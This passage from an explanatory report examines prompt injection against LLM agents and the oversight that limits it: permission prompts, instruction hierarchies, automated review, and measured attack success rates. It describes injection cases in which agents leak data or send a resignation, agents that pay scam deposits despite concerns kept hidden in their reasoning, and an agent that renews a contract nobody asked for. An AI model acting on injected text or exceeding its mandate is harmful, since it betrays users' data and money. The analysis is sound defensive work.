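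*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between fatigue and security. Choosing "always allow" spares the user future prompts but silently widens what the agent may do. Approval for a whole session has a similar effect, but it ends with the session. Adding an expiry date to each allow-rule would make longer-lasting permissions end too, though users would see a few more prompts.

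### Inattention or earned trust?

On a more favourable view, much of the rise in approval reflects good judgement rather than fatigue. People who have seen an agent behave well a thousand times have learned something true about it, and reading the next prompt as carefully as the first would waste their time.

A simple calculation shows when skipping a prompt makes sense. Reading it is worth the effort if

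p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that reading the prompt leads the person to stop it, H is the cost of the harm and c is the cost of reading. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, reading catches half of those, and ten seconds of the user's time is worth ten cents. Reading then pays only if the harm would cost more than $2,000. A sensible person would skip a prompt to run a routine test and read one that could delete a company's database.

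A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (it earlier reported 93%), but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the proposed actions were fine. Which actions are fine is also partly a matter of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who rated the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

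Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of single permissions but 39% of plans. This shows that people who click through permission prompts still give some thought to the agent's work. It is weaker evidence that they should reject more permissions. A plan contains many choices on which a user may have a view, and rejecting it is often a way to ask for a different approach. Once the user has agreed to a plan, most of its steps should be acceptable. We would therefore expect a large difference between the two rates whether users approve permissions out of trust or inattention.

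The comments on pull requests also don't settle whether reviewers became less careful. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer whose trust in an agent was rational would approve more of its work but inspect it as closely as before. They found that reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.556, and they take this as a sign of habituation. But reviewers comment largely to point out problems, so if they found fewer problems, they would approve more and comment less even if they read every line. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality over time, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out rational trust.

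The older studies of warnings provide better evidence. Anderson and colleagues and Vance and colleagues both tested warnings that changed their appearance each time they were shown, and people's attention to these fell much more slowly. In the three-week field experiment, people who saw the changing warnings also continued to heed them more. A new colour or layout isn't evidence of whether an app is safe, so someone who was only weighing evidence would have no reason to respond to it. Attention also partly recovered overnight, and trust based on a good record shouldn't fade that quickly. At least some of the decline in those studies must therefore have been habituation.

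Most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%), which fits the calculation above. Others approved without much thought because they were in a hurry, a reason unrelated to how trustworthy the agent is. Anthropic's testers didn't look harder when it mattered, but the harm to them was close to zero, so by the same calculation looking harder might not have been worth the effort.

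An agent's good record with ordinary pages can justify trusting it on similar pages, but that record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a page written to misdirect it. A reviewer who skims because nearly every request has been safe can therefore approve the one request that the attacker wanted. Attackers may also take advantage of a reviewer who is already tired from answering harmless requests.

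*Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each question about a routine action leaves less attention for a dangerous one. Asking fewer routine questions makes sense whether people have good reason to skip the prompts or have stopped noticing them, because the prompts are of little use in either case. A system that sends its reviewer five requests a day may be safer than one that sends five hundred, provided the five include the dangerous actions.

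The reason a user keeps approving actions matters for products that learn from past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. If a product stopped asking about an action after twenty approvals, and the user had read only the first few prompts, its permanent permission would be based mostly on prompts the user hadn't read.

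## When does an agent act on an instruction it has read?

An agent that reads an injected instruction may not follow it, and following it may not cause harm. The hotel's attempt can fail at any of several steps between reading and harm, often before the traveller has anything to approve.

### From reading to harm

Suppose the hotel wants the traveller's phone number and card number, and an agent has been comparing rooms across the five sites.

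| Step | What happens | How the attempt can stop here |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The passage enters the context with the rest of the page | The agent never opens the page, or the software that converts the page drops the passage |
| Attribution | The model treats the passage as the traveller's wish, the developer's rule or the hotel's text | The model treats it as something the hotel wrote |
| Response | The model ignores the passage, reports it or adopts it | The model carries on comparing rooms, or warns the traveller |
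| Tool call | The model requests an action, such as a message containing the numbers | The model has no card number to include, or no tool that sends messages |
| Permission | Software checks the request and may ask the traveller | A rule blocks the recipient, or the traveller refuses |
| Effect | The message leaves and somebody uses the numbers | The message bounces, or the bank declines the charge |

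Attribution and response describe the model's behaviour, not separate parts of the software. In most agents, the same model reads the page and writes the next tool call, and nothing records whose instruction it took the passage to be. A model can also report a passage and still act on it, as happened in a few runs of the summarising tests by Khodayari and colleagues.

An agent that adopts an injected instruction can act on it in two ways, which Wen and colleagues call control-flow and data-flow manipulation. In control-flow manipulation, the agent uses a tool the task didn't call for, such as sending an email in the middle of a room search. In data-flow manipulation, it uses the expected tool with altered inputs, such as entering the wrong hotel in the right booking form. A list of permitted tools can stop the email but not the wrong booking, because the booking form is a tool the task requires.

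The permission step also depends on what information the software has about an action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. A click can open a menu or confirm a payment, and a check that receives only "click" can't distinguish between them.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides known incidents into stages and finds that attacks have grown from two stages to five. Some now leave an instruction that persists into later sessions. Many of these incidents were demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to publish ambitious attacks, so the trend is better evidence of what is possible than of what ordinary users encounter.

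### Training on whose instructions rank higher

AI companies try to stop attacks at the attribution step by training models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, then tool. Text from a web page arrives as a tool's output, so it ranks last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one.

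The training uses reinforcement learning. Developers generate conversations with conflicting instructions and reward the model for obeying the higher-ranked one. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with this method. A model may fail because an instruction was too complicated rather than because it ranked the sources wrongly. Some conflicts are too subtle to grade reliably. A model can learn to earn rewards by refusing nearly everything.

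OpenAI therefore kept the training tasks very simple. For example, a higher-ranked message tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no", a lower-ranked one is written to make it do something else, and a short program checks the answer. After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 on a test of conflicts between developers and users, up from 0.83. It also resisted injected instructions better on both benchmarks OpenAI tried. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training may have made ordinary answers slightly worse.

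Models seem to apply the ranking less reliably to tool outputs than to users' messages. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system's instructions in 84.6% of tests where a user's message conflicted with them, but followed the user's request in only 69.6% of tests where text from a tool conflicted with it. The two sets of tests posed different problems, which may explain part of the gap. Individual models' overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

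Some of the injected instructions asked only for things like emoji or capital letters, so the 69.6% does not measure harm. Models were better at protecting information and refusing unauthorised tool calls than at preventing injections from changing their answers or disrupting the user's task. The hotel would therefore probably find it easier to slant the comparison than to obtain the card number. McCauley and colleagues also warned the models not to trust tool outputs, which helped some but not others.

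Ranking instructions works only if the model recognises a conflict. If the hotel's page asks readers to include a phone number with every enquiry, that doesn't obviously conflict with a request to book a room. OpenAI's summary of the ranking, read literally, would let the model comply. McCauley and colleagues apply a stricter standard, in which a tool's output supplies information but has no authority to add instructions, even if the agent could still finish the original task.

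### Requests that resemble the task

An agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads on a page. A booking form may include an instruction to choose dates before searching, and an agent that ignored it could fail to find a room. *AlignSentinel* (2026), a method for detecting prompt injection, therefore separates instructions that conflict with the user's request from those that fit it. This gives attackers a reason to write instructions that seem to fit the request.

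According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as a direct command added to a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring these commands, the most effective attacks came to resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that read like a colleague's follow-up about a staff reorganisation but was designed to make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an outsider. It worked in 50% of tests with one user request.

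That request asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on the company's process for new employees, so the malicious email looked relevant to the task. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for an email on an unrelated subject, so it is unclear how much this apparent relevance mattered. OpenAI compares detecting such an email to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss these attacks for the same reason.

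An injected instruction can fit the task even better if the assistant adapts it to the user. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the provider knew nothing about the user and changed no facts about its offer. It gave only general directions, which the assistant turned into personal reasons. In longer conversations, the provider's goal could keep shaping the assistant's replies after the simulated user objected. A hotel that steered an assistant this way might get a recommendation in which every sentence was true and relevant.

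### How broadly the user phrases the job

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of Atlas, the company's browser, to avoid requests that let the agent take whatever action it thinks necessary, because wide latitude makes it easier for malicious content to influence the agent. This follows from how ranking works, since a broader request conflicts with fewer actions. The hotel can influence an agent more easily when a traveller has asked it to "sort out the weekend" than when the traveller has asked for a table of five prices. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and one of them misleads the agent into finding bank statements in the same mailbox and sharing them.

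An agent can act on an instruction it has read even when the user's request is narrow. In a demonstration described in the Atlas post, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email, treated the instruction in it as authoritative, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. It never wrote the reply. OpenAI had found this weakness with its own automated attacker, and then trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks.

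Some ways of narrowing a request can increase the risk. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested developers' instructions to models that screen emails for phishing. When the instructions focused on whether the domains in an email matched, GPT-4o-mini concentrated on that sign and caught only 30.1% of one class of phishing. A travel-booking agent told to check only price and breakfast could similarly overlook a suspicious payee. Limiting what the agent may do is probably safer than limiting what it looks out for.

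### Why adoption alone does no harm

An agent's tool call has no effect until software carries it out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent fixing a bug. A file in the project contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Even if the agent tries to follow them, the project's rules block both changes, and the agent may propose a fix but not put it into use. The attack may waste time, but it doesn't change the finished product.

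The guide suggests finding an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious result it can produce before someone or something else must make a separate decision. If the traveller's agent can fill in a booking form but must ask before submitting it, the most it can do through that form is leave it filled in but unsubmitted. The limit has to cover every route, however. If the agent has already read private data, requiring approval before it sends a message doesn't undo that or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

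A slanted recommendation is an exception, because, as in the manual workflow, it needs only a traveller who believes it.

Browser agents from Google and OpenAI both add checks before the model's decisions take effect. In Chrome, as Parker described it in December 2025, one model reads the pages and plans the next action. Google trains this planner to prefer the user's instructions but assumes that web pages can still mislead it. The separate reviewing model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. If the reviewer vetoes an action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures the planner can hand the task back to the user.

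Chrome also restricts where the agent can act. Another check, which has no access to the page's text either, determines which sites are relevant to the task. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, though the first version tracked only the second list. When the model composes a web address itself, the browser accepts only known public addresses, because a made-up one could carry private data. The model never has direct access to saved passwords.

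An instruction to send the traveller's details to an unrelated site would have to get past all of these safeguards, but one to prefer a particular hotel might not trigger any of them, because the user asked for a hotel booking and the reviewing model can't compare the five pages.

OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, a check called Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party. If it finds any, the product either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI bases this approach on the idea that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

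### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns people who assemble their own tools that an agent can leak data to an attacker if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content through which the attacker can reach the model, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Companies that fixed such leaks in their products usually did it by blocking the agent's way of sending data out.

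It is hard to be sure that an agent cannot send data to an attacker. Besides the automatically loaded images described earlier, Willison mentions links that the user clicks as a way for data to leak. A single tool can also supply all three capabilities. An email tool, for example, reads private messages, receives text from strangers and can send replies.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea into a rule for developers. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The third property is broader than Willison's because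 it includes actions such as deleting a file or booking a room, which can do damage without leaking data.

| Workflow | Untrusted content | Private data | Sending data or changing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The pages the traveller pastes in | Whatever the traveller types | Only the traveller, unless the chat product loads outside content |
| Semi-automatic | Any page the agent opens | Any account or detail within the agent's reach | The agent, after approval |
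| Fully agentic | Any page the agent opens | Any account or detail within the agent's reach | The agent, without approval |

The manual workflow usually satisfies the rule without extra effort, while the semi-automatic workflow satisfies it only if a person approves the agent's actions. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and has the user's private information. To control the third property, Meta would have a person confirm every action, such as a reservation or a deposit, and would not let the agent visit web addresses it had constructed itself. Requiring confirmation treats a person's approval as if it removed a capability, although people approve many harmful actions. Meta acknowledges this weakness, giving the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

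An agent that books a hotel with no person checking its actions breaks the rule unless something else checks them reliably. The traveller could reduce the exposure by having one agent compare hotels without access to any accounts, then starting a new session to make the booking. But the booking still combines all three properties, because the hotel's form is untrusted content, the traveller's name and number are private, and submitting the form sends them out. A slanted choice of hotel would also carry over from the first session. Meta doesn't intend the rule to prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, so even an agent that follows it can recommend the wrong hotel.

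### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on other people's behalf long before language models existed. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could tell it where to save debugging information. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

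The hotel can't open the traveller's mailbox, but the traveller's agent can. If an injected instruction leads the agent to open it, a mail server that checks only whether the agent has permission will allow the access.

Hardy's solution was to tie permission to the request, so that whoever named a file would also have to supply the right to write to it. OpenAI's related advice to companies is to give each task short-lived permissions for particular resources and actions, because a valid credential does not authorise everything an agent could do with it. For example, a permission to contact only the chosen hotel would prevent the agent from sending the card number anywhere else, but it would not help if that hotel was the attacker.

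The analogy is imperfect because a language model often recognises a trick, whereas Hardy's compiler could not tell a suspicious file name from an ordinary one. But a programmer could repair the compiler once and expect it to behave the same way every time, while a model that resists an injected instruction today may follow the same request tomorrow if it is worded differently.

### When the user's own request becomes the reason

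Agents also misuse their users' authority on pages that contain no injected instruction. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, rental listings and investment schemes, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them. Each site showed a sign of the fraud before the agent could pay or hand over details. Agents did so anyway in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. The same models completed at least 94% of the tasks on 53 legitimate sites.

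Many of the deceived agents had mentioned the problem. One agent booking a rental questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. In 220 of the 492 runs where the agent was deceived, it mentioned a risk specific to the site before the final step. In a separate count, 354 deceived agents had voiced concern, and 317 of them cited the user's request as their reason to proceed. Some treated a spending limit as approval of fees the user had never heard of.

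Agents that stopped often cited the same request. In 1,230 of the 1,700 runs where the agent held back and warned the user, it said the request did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions, so the request alone can't explain why some went ahead. Wu and colleagues caution that these are the agents' stated reasons, which may not be what caused their decisions.

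The agents seem able to recognise most of the scams that deceive them. When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. But the question itself drew their attention to fraud, so they may not have recognised it while working. Adding a sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying, cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested. It also reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed deception by only about 1 point.

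The agents proceeded in 28% of scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. So on a fraudulent hotel site, the traveller might be more likely to lose a deposit than a card number. Someone supervising the agent might also get no warning. In 220 runs, the agent was deceived and the model noted a specific concern, but in 164 of them the concern appeared in the model's reasoning and in none of its messages.

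The researchers had to add the sign of fraud to about half of the sites, because the original pages often revealed nothing until after payment. Real scams may therefore be harder to detect than these. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether a traveller would have done better.

Fraud, injection and an agent that takes too much initiative can all lead to the same unwanted payment. A fraudulent page contains false information aimed at any reader, and the agent is deceived while doing the user's task. An injected instruction on a page directs the AI system towards somebody else's goal. An agent that takes too much initiative can make the payment without any attacker being involved. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the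 agent's limits, but nobody has asked it to enter into a new contract.

Training a model to rank instructions targets injection, but does little about fraud, where there may be no competing instruction to rank, or about excess initiative, where the agent is trying to help the user. These problems can overlap. The fake documentation in Zscaler's report, for example, hid instructions for AI readers on a fraudulent site. Wu and colleagues suggest checking the important terms of a transaction before the final action. Comparing the payee, amount and conditions with what the traveller asked for could catch an unwanted deposit, whether injection, fraud or excess initiative caused it.

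## How often do current agents act on injected instructions?

In a July 2026 comparison, agents carried out injected instructions in 0% to 19% of attempts, depending on the model and on whether software reviewed its actions. The lowest rates are well below those published for models of late 2025, although the tests differ. But nobody had adapted the attacks to the models being compared. A researcher who built an attack for one of the best-scoring products reported that it worked 80% of the time.

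### Claude and GPT agents against the same attacks

Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to run the comparison. Trajectory Labs tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario 10 times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if the agent did something that would have irreversibly harmed a real user, such as sending out private data or making a fraudulent payment.

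| Agent and model | Automated review of actions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | On | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | On | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Off, with full access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Two cases are too few to show that automated review helped Claude at all. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages work out to 137 successes without review and 42 with it, so review clearly helped there, preventing about two thirds of the successful attacks.

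The true rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a true rate above about 0.42%, or one in 240, would be unlikely, because the chance of seeing no successes at a rate of p, (1 − p)^720, would be below 5%. But the 720 attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios. If every repeat of a scenario came out the same way, there would be only 72 separate results, and a rate of 4% would still be plausible.

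Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. This could have affected the results in either direction. Newer Claude models may share some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses, which would have made the test harder for them than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Or Anthropic may have fixed those weaknesses in the newer models, which would have made the test easier for them. In either case, the attackers could not adjust their attacks based on how the tested models responded.

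The evaluation also left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Both agents instead used the same simple browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying models. They don't measure how often Claude in Chrome or OpenAI's browser would give away a traveller's card number. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when it had to work in the browser from screenshots than when tools returned text, so a product's browser safeguards could matter a good deal.

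The models also ran at different reasoning levels, with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum and the Claude models at "high". OpenAI released a new version of its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change them. The company that paid for the comparison had the better results, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

The comparison counted only harmful actions, so a rate of zero is relevant to the hotel's attempt to get the card number but not to its attempt to get an undeserved recommendation.

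### Results from the companies' own tests

AI companies also publish results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's cards separate direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in an August 2026 update but on 3.77% of indirect ones. The related models Terra and Luna failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks.

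Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a similar gap for the next model. According to OpenAI's October 7 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for agents that read web pages, and it means that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. If OpenAI used the same indirect tests for both models, the failure rate fell by about a quarter between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

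The direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained through self-play and rewarded for finding successful attacks. They are therefore a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks. The indirect figures are averages over OpenAI's test environments. They don't measure how well an attacker would do by studying one particular agent and repeatedly revising the attack against it.

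OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is also about a fifth of the 19.03% that Trajectory Labs measured for the same model with full access. Both can be correct, because the attacks, tasks and tools were different. An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model, so comparing one company's figure with another's can mislead.

Anthropic's cards report results separately for coding and browsing. VentureBeat describes the results for Claude Opus 4.8, a model that came before Opus 5. The coding test used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that adapts to its target model. Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. For browsing, Anthropic had professional testers attack the model in 129 web environments kept out of its training. VentureBeat's headline gives a hijack rate of 31% before the safeguards engaged.

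Opus 5 did much better. The technology news site The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, presumably the same set. That result holds only with automated review switched on, so it isn't directly comparable with the 31%. Some of the improvement comes from the model and some from the safeguards around it. Even if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic also reports that, across its tests of Opus 5 as an agent, the largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection.

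Progress from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the new model more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model says only that it performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models tested. A model can therefore get better at ignoring a hostile web page while becoming more willing to help a hostile user.

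Other companies have published less. VentureBeat reports that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack success rates, so outsiders can't judge how often an attack on that model would work. VentureBeat also raises a problem with companies testing their own models. Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results for that model's own card. This is a reason to want outside tests as well, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

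These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, six weeks after the GPT-6 Sol update. In the same month, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model and differ only in how permissive their safeguards are (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The July comparison therefore describes the predecessors of today's leading models. The newer models may well resist the same attacks better, but attackers have also had several more months to develop new attacks.

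### Attackers who retry or adapt

Testing a single attempt understates the risk, because someone who controls a web page can change it and wait for the next visitor. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test using very strong attacks, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rival models at the time did worse, with rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

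Retries are much less effective against newer models. In another Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. These rates can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.5, because the attacks were probably not equally strong, but the rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same test.

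The most serious challenge to the near-zero results came from an attack on a target chosen in advance. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how Johann Rehberger, whom Willison considers one of the most credible researchers in the field, got Claude Code to run an attacker's program on the user's computer. Claude Code was using Opus 5 with automated review switched on. Rehberger reports that the attack works 80% of the time. In a few cases, the automated review made matters worse by blocking the agent when it tried to stop the harmful program.

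| Test | Model | Successful attacks | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with automated review | 0% | No |
| Gray Swan, reported for Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The attacker could retry |
| Gray Swan's Shade, coding | Opus 4.8, with safeguards | 2.09% per attempt | Yes, automatically |
| Gray Swan, very strong attacks | Opus 4.5 | 63% after 100 attempts | The attacker could retry |
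| Rehberger | Opus 5, with automated review | 80% | Yes, by hand |

Willison's post appeared less than three weeks after Anthropic had reported no successes in 720 attempts against the same model and the same kind of review. The two results measure different things. Trajectory Labs tested how often a varied set of existing attacks works, while Rehberger looked for one that works and reported how reliable it was. Rehberger's finding shows that an attack can work most of the time even when a test on unseen attacks found no successes. It doesn't show how many other attacks exist or how long it takes to find them.

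Old attacks have largely stopped working on the best models, and most injected text on the live web is cruder than anything in these tests, so a user whose agent encounters a reused attack is now fairly safe. This gives some support to The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser. The claim is much weaker against a determined attacker who buys access to a particular product and practises on it. They can run thousands of trials in private and put the text on a public page only once it works, so neither the company nor the user sees the failures.

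### Disclosed weaknesses in AI browsers

Security researchers have found such attacks in products people already use. In June 2026 the security company LayerX published a weakness in five AI browsers and Anthropic's browser extension. In its demonstration, the user asked the agent to do a task on the attacker's page. All six agents then copied login credentials from an account where the user was signed in and sent them to the attacker. LayerX had planted fake credentials for the test, and it reported no real victims.

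| Product | Company | When LayerX told the company | Status LayerX reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | Perplexity | October 20, 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | Fellou | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

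By LayerX's account, only one of the six companies had a working fix, although five had been given eight months' notice. LayerX sells browser security and gains from alarming findings, and the companies may have changed their products since. LayerX showed that all six agents could fail in this way, but not how often they would.

LayerX recommends that an AI browser ask the user before it reads data from a signed-in account, and argues that asking would have stopped this attack. An alert user would plausibly refuse, seeing no connection between the task and the account. But LayerX didn't test whether this works on people, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command. VentureBeat quotes Willison as saying it is unfair to tell ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection.

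*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, traces problems like this to the design of the products. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website's code from reading another site's data. An AI agent built into the browser can read all the sites where the user is signed in, so it can carry information between sites despite this rule. The researchers demonstrated data theft and confusion between a user's sessions. They recommend that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents.

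Trail of Bits did not name the products because the affected companies declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on a publication date that leaves time for a fix. Users can't tell from the report whether their browser is affected. The companies' refusal, and the failure of three companies to answer LayerX, suggest that some AI browser makers are not set up to handle such reports, or don't want to.

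The problem isn't limited to browsers. Cross recalls EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a user's data without any action by the user. A permission prompt could have helped only if the product had shown one before the data left.

### What a low rate means over many encounters

A low success rate for one attempt can add up to a high chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

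1 − (1 − p)^n

For the rates measured in 2026, the formula gives the following results.

| Rate per attempt | Source of the rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | Claude models without automated review | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 2.87% | GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | 25% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5.83% | GPT-5.6 Sol with automated review | 45% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

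An attempt here means one time the agent reads an injected instruction, not every page it opens. About one page in 124,000 in the web archive contains an injected instruction, so an agent that opened pages at random would need to read about 124 million pages to encounter 1,000 injected instructions. For one traveller who books a few trips a year, a rate of 0.09% is close to negligible.

If 1,000 travellers' agents read the hotel's page, each traveller still runs a 0.09% risk, but the hotel has a 59% chance of getting at least one card number. The hotel spends nothing extra on the attempts that fail. The company that makes the agent also has to consider all its users together, because a rate that is acceptable for each user can still mean a steady number of victims.

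The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, though. The 42 successful attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol with automated review could have come from four scenarios in which the attack worked all ten times and a fifth in which it worked twice, or from 42 scenarios in which it worked once each. The average success rate is 5.83% in both cases, but the chance of at least one success in ten runs of a randomly chosen scenario is 7% in the first case and 58% in the second. The formula's 45% is right for ten attacks picked at random and tried once each, but it can be far off for one page that an agent reads ten times.

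When some targets are more vulnerable than others, and each target's vulnerability stays the same, the formula overestimates the chance that at least one of several attempts on the same target succeeds. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, so later attempts are mostly on the hard ones. Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. At a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

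Adaptation has the opposite effect. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so p rises with n, and a rate measured with fixed attacks can be far too low. Rehberger's 80%, for example, is much higher than zero successes in 720 would suggest.

Failures are also linked across users, because millions of people use the same few models. A passage that works on one traveller's agent will probably work on many others that have the same model and a similar request. An average of 0.09% might therefore mean almost no successful attacks for months, then a large number in the few days after somebody finds wording that works. Fixes also reach many users at once. After OpenAI corrected the weakness that LayerX reported in Atlas, that attack should have stopped working for everyone with the updated browser.

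## Which forms of oversight reduce the risk?

A product can ask its user fewer questions by having software review the agent's actions, by saving questions for a few well-chosen moments, or by limiting what the agent can reach. Most products already mix these methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users limit where the agent could work, 15 asked for approval during the task, and 14 let users write rules. None used a model to check every action against the user's request.

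That last count is out of date. Anthropic's auto mode does roughly this, and it became the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

### How auto mode works

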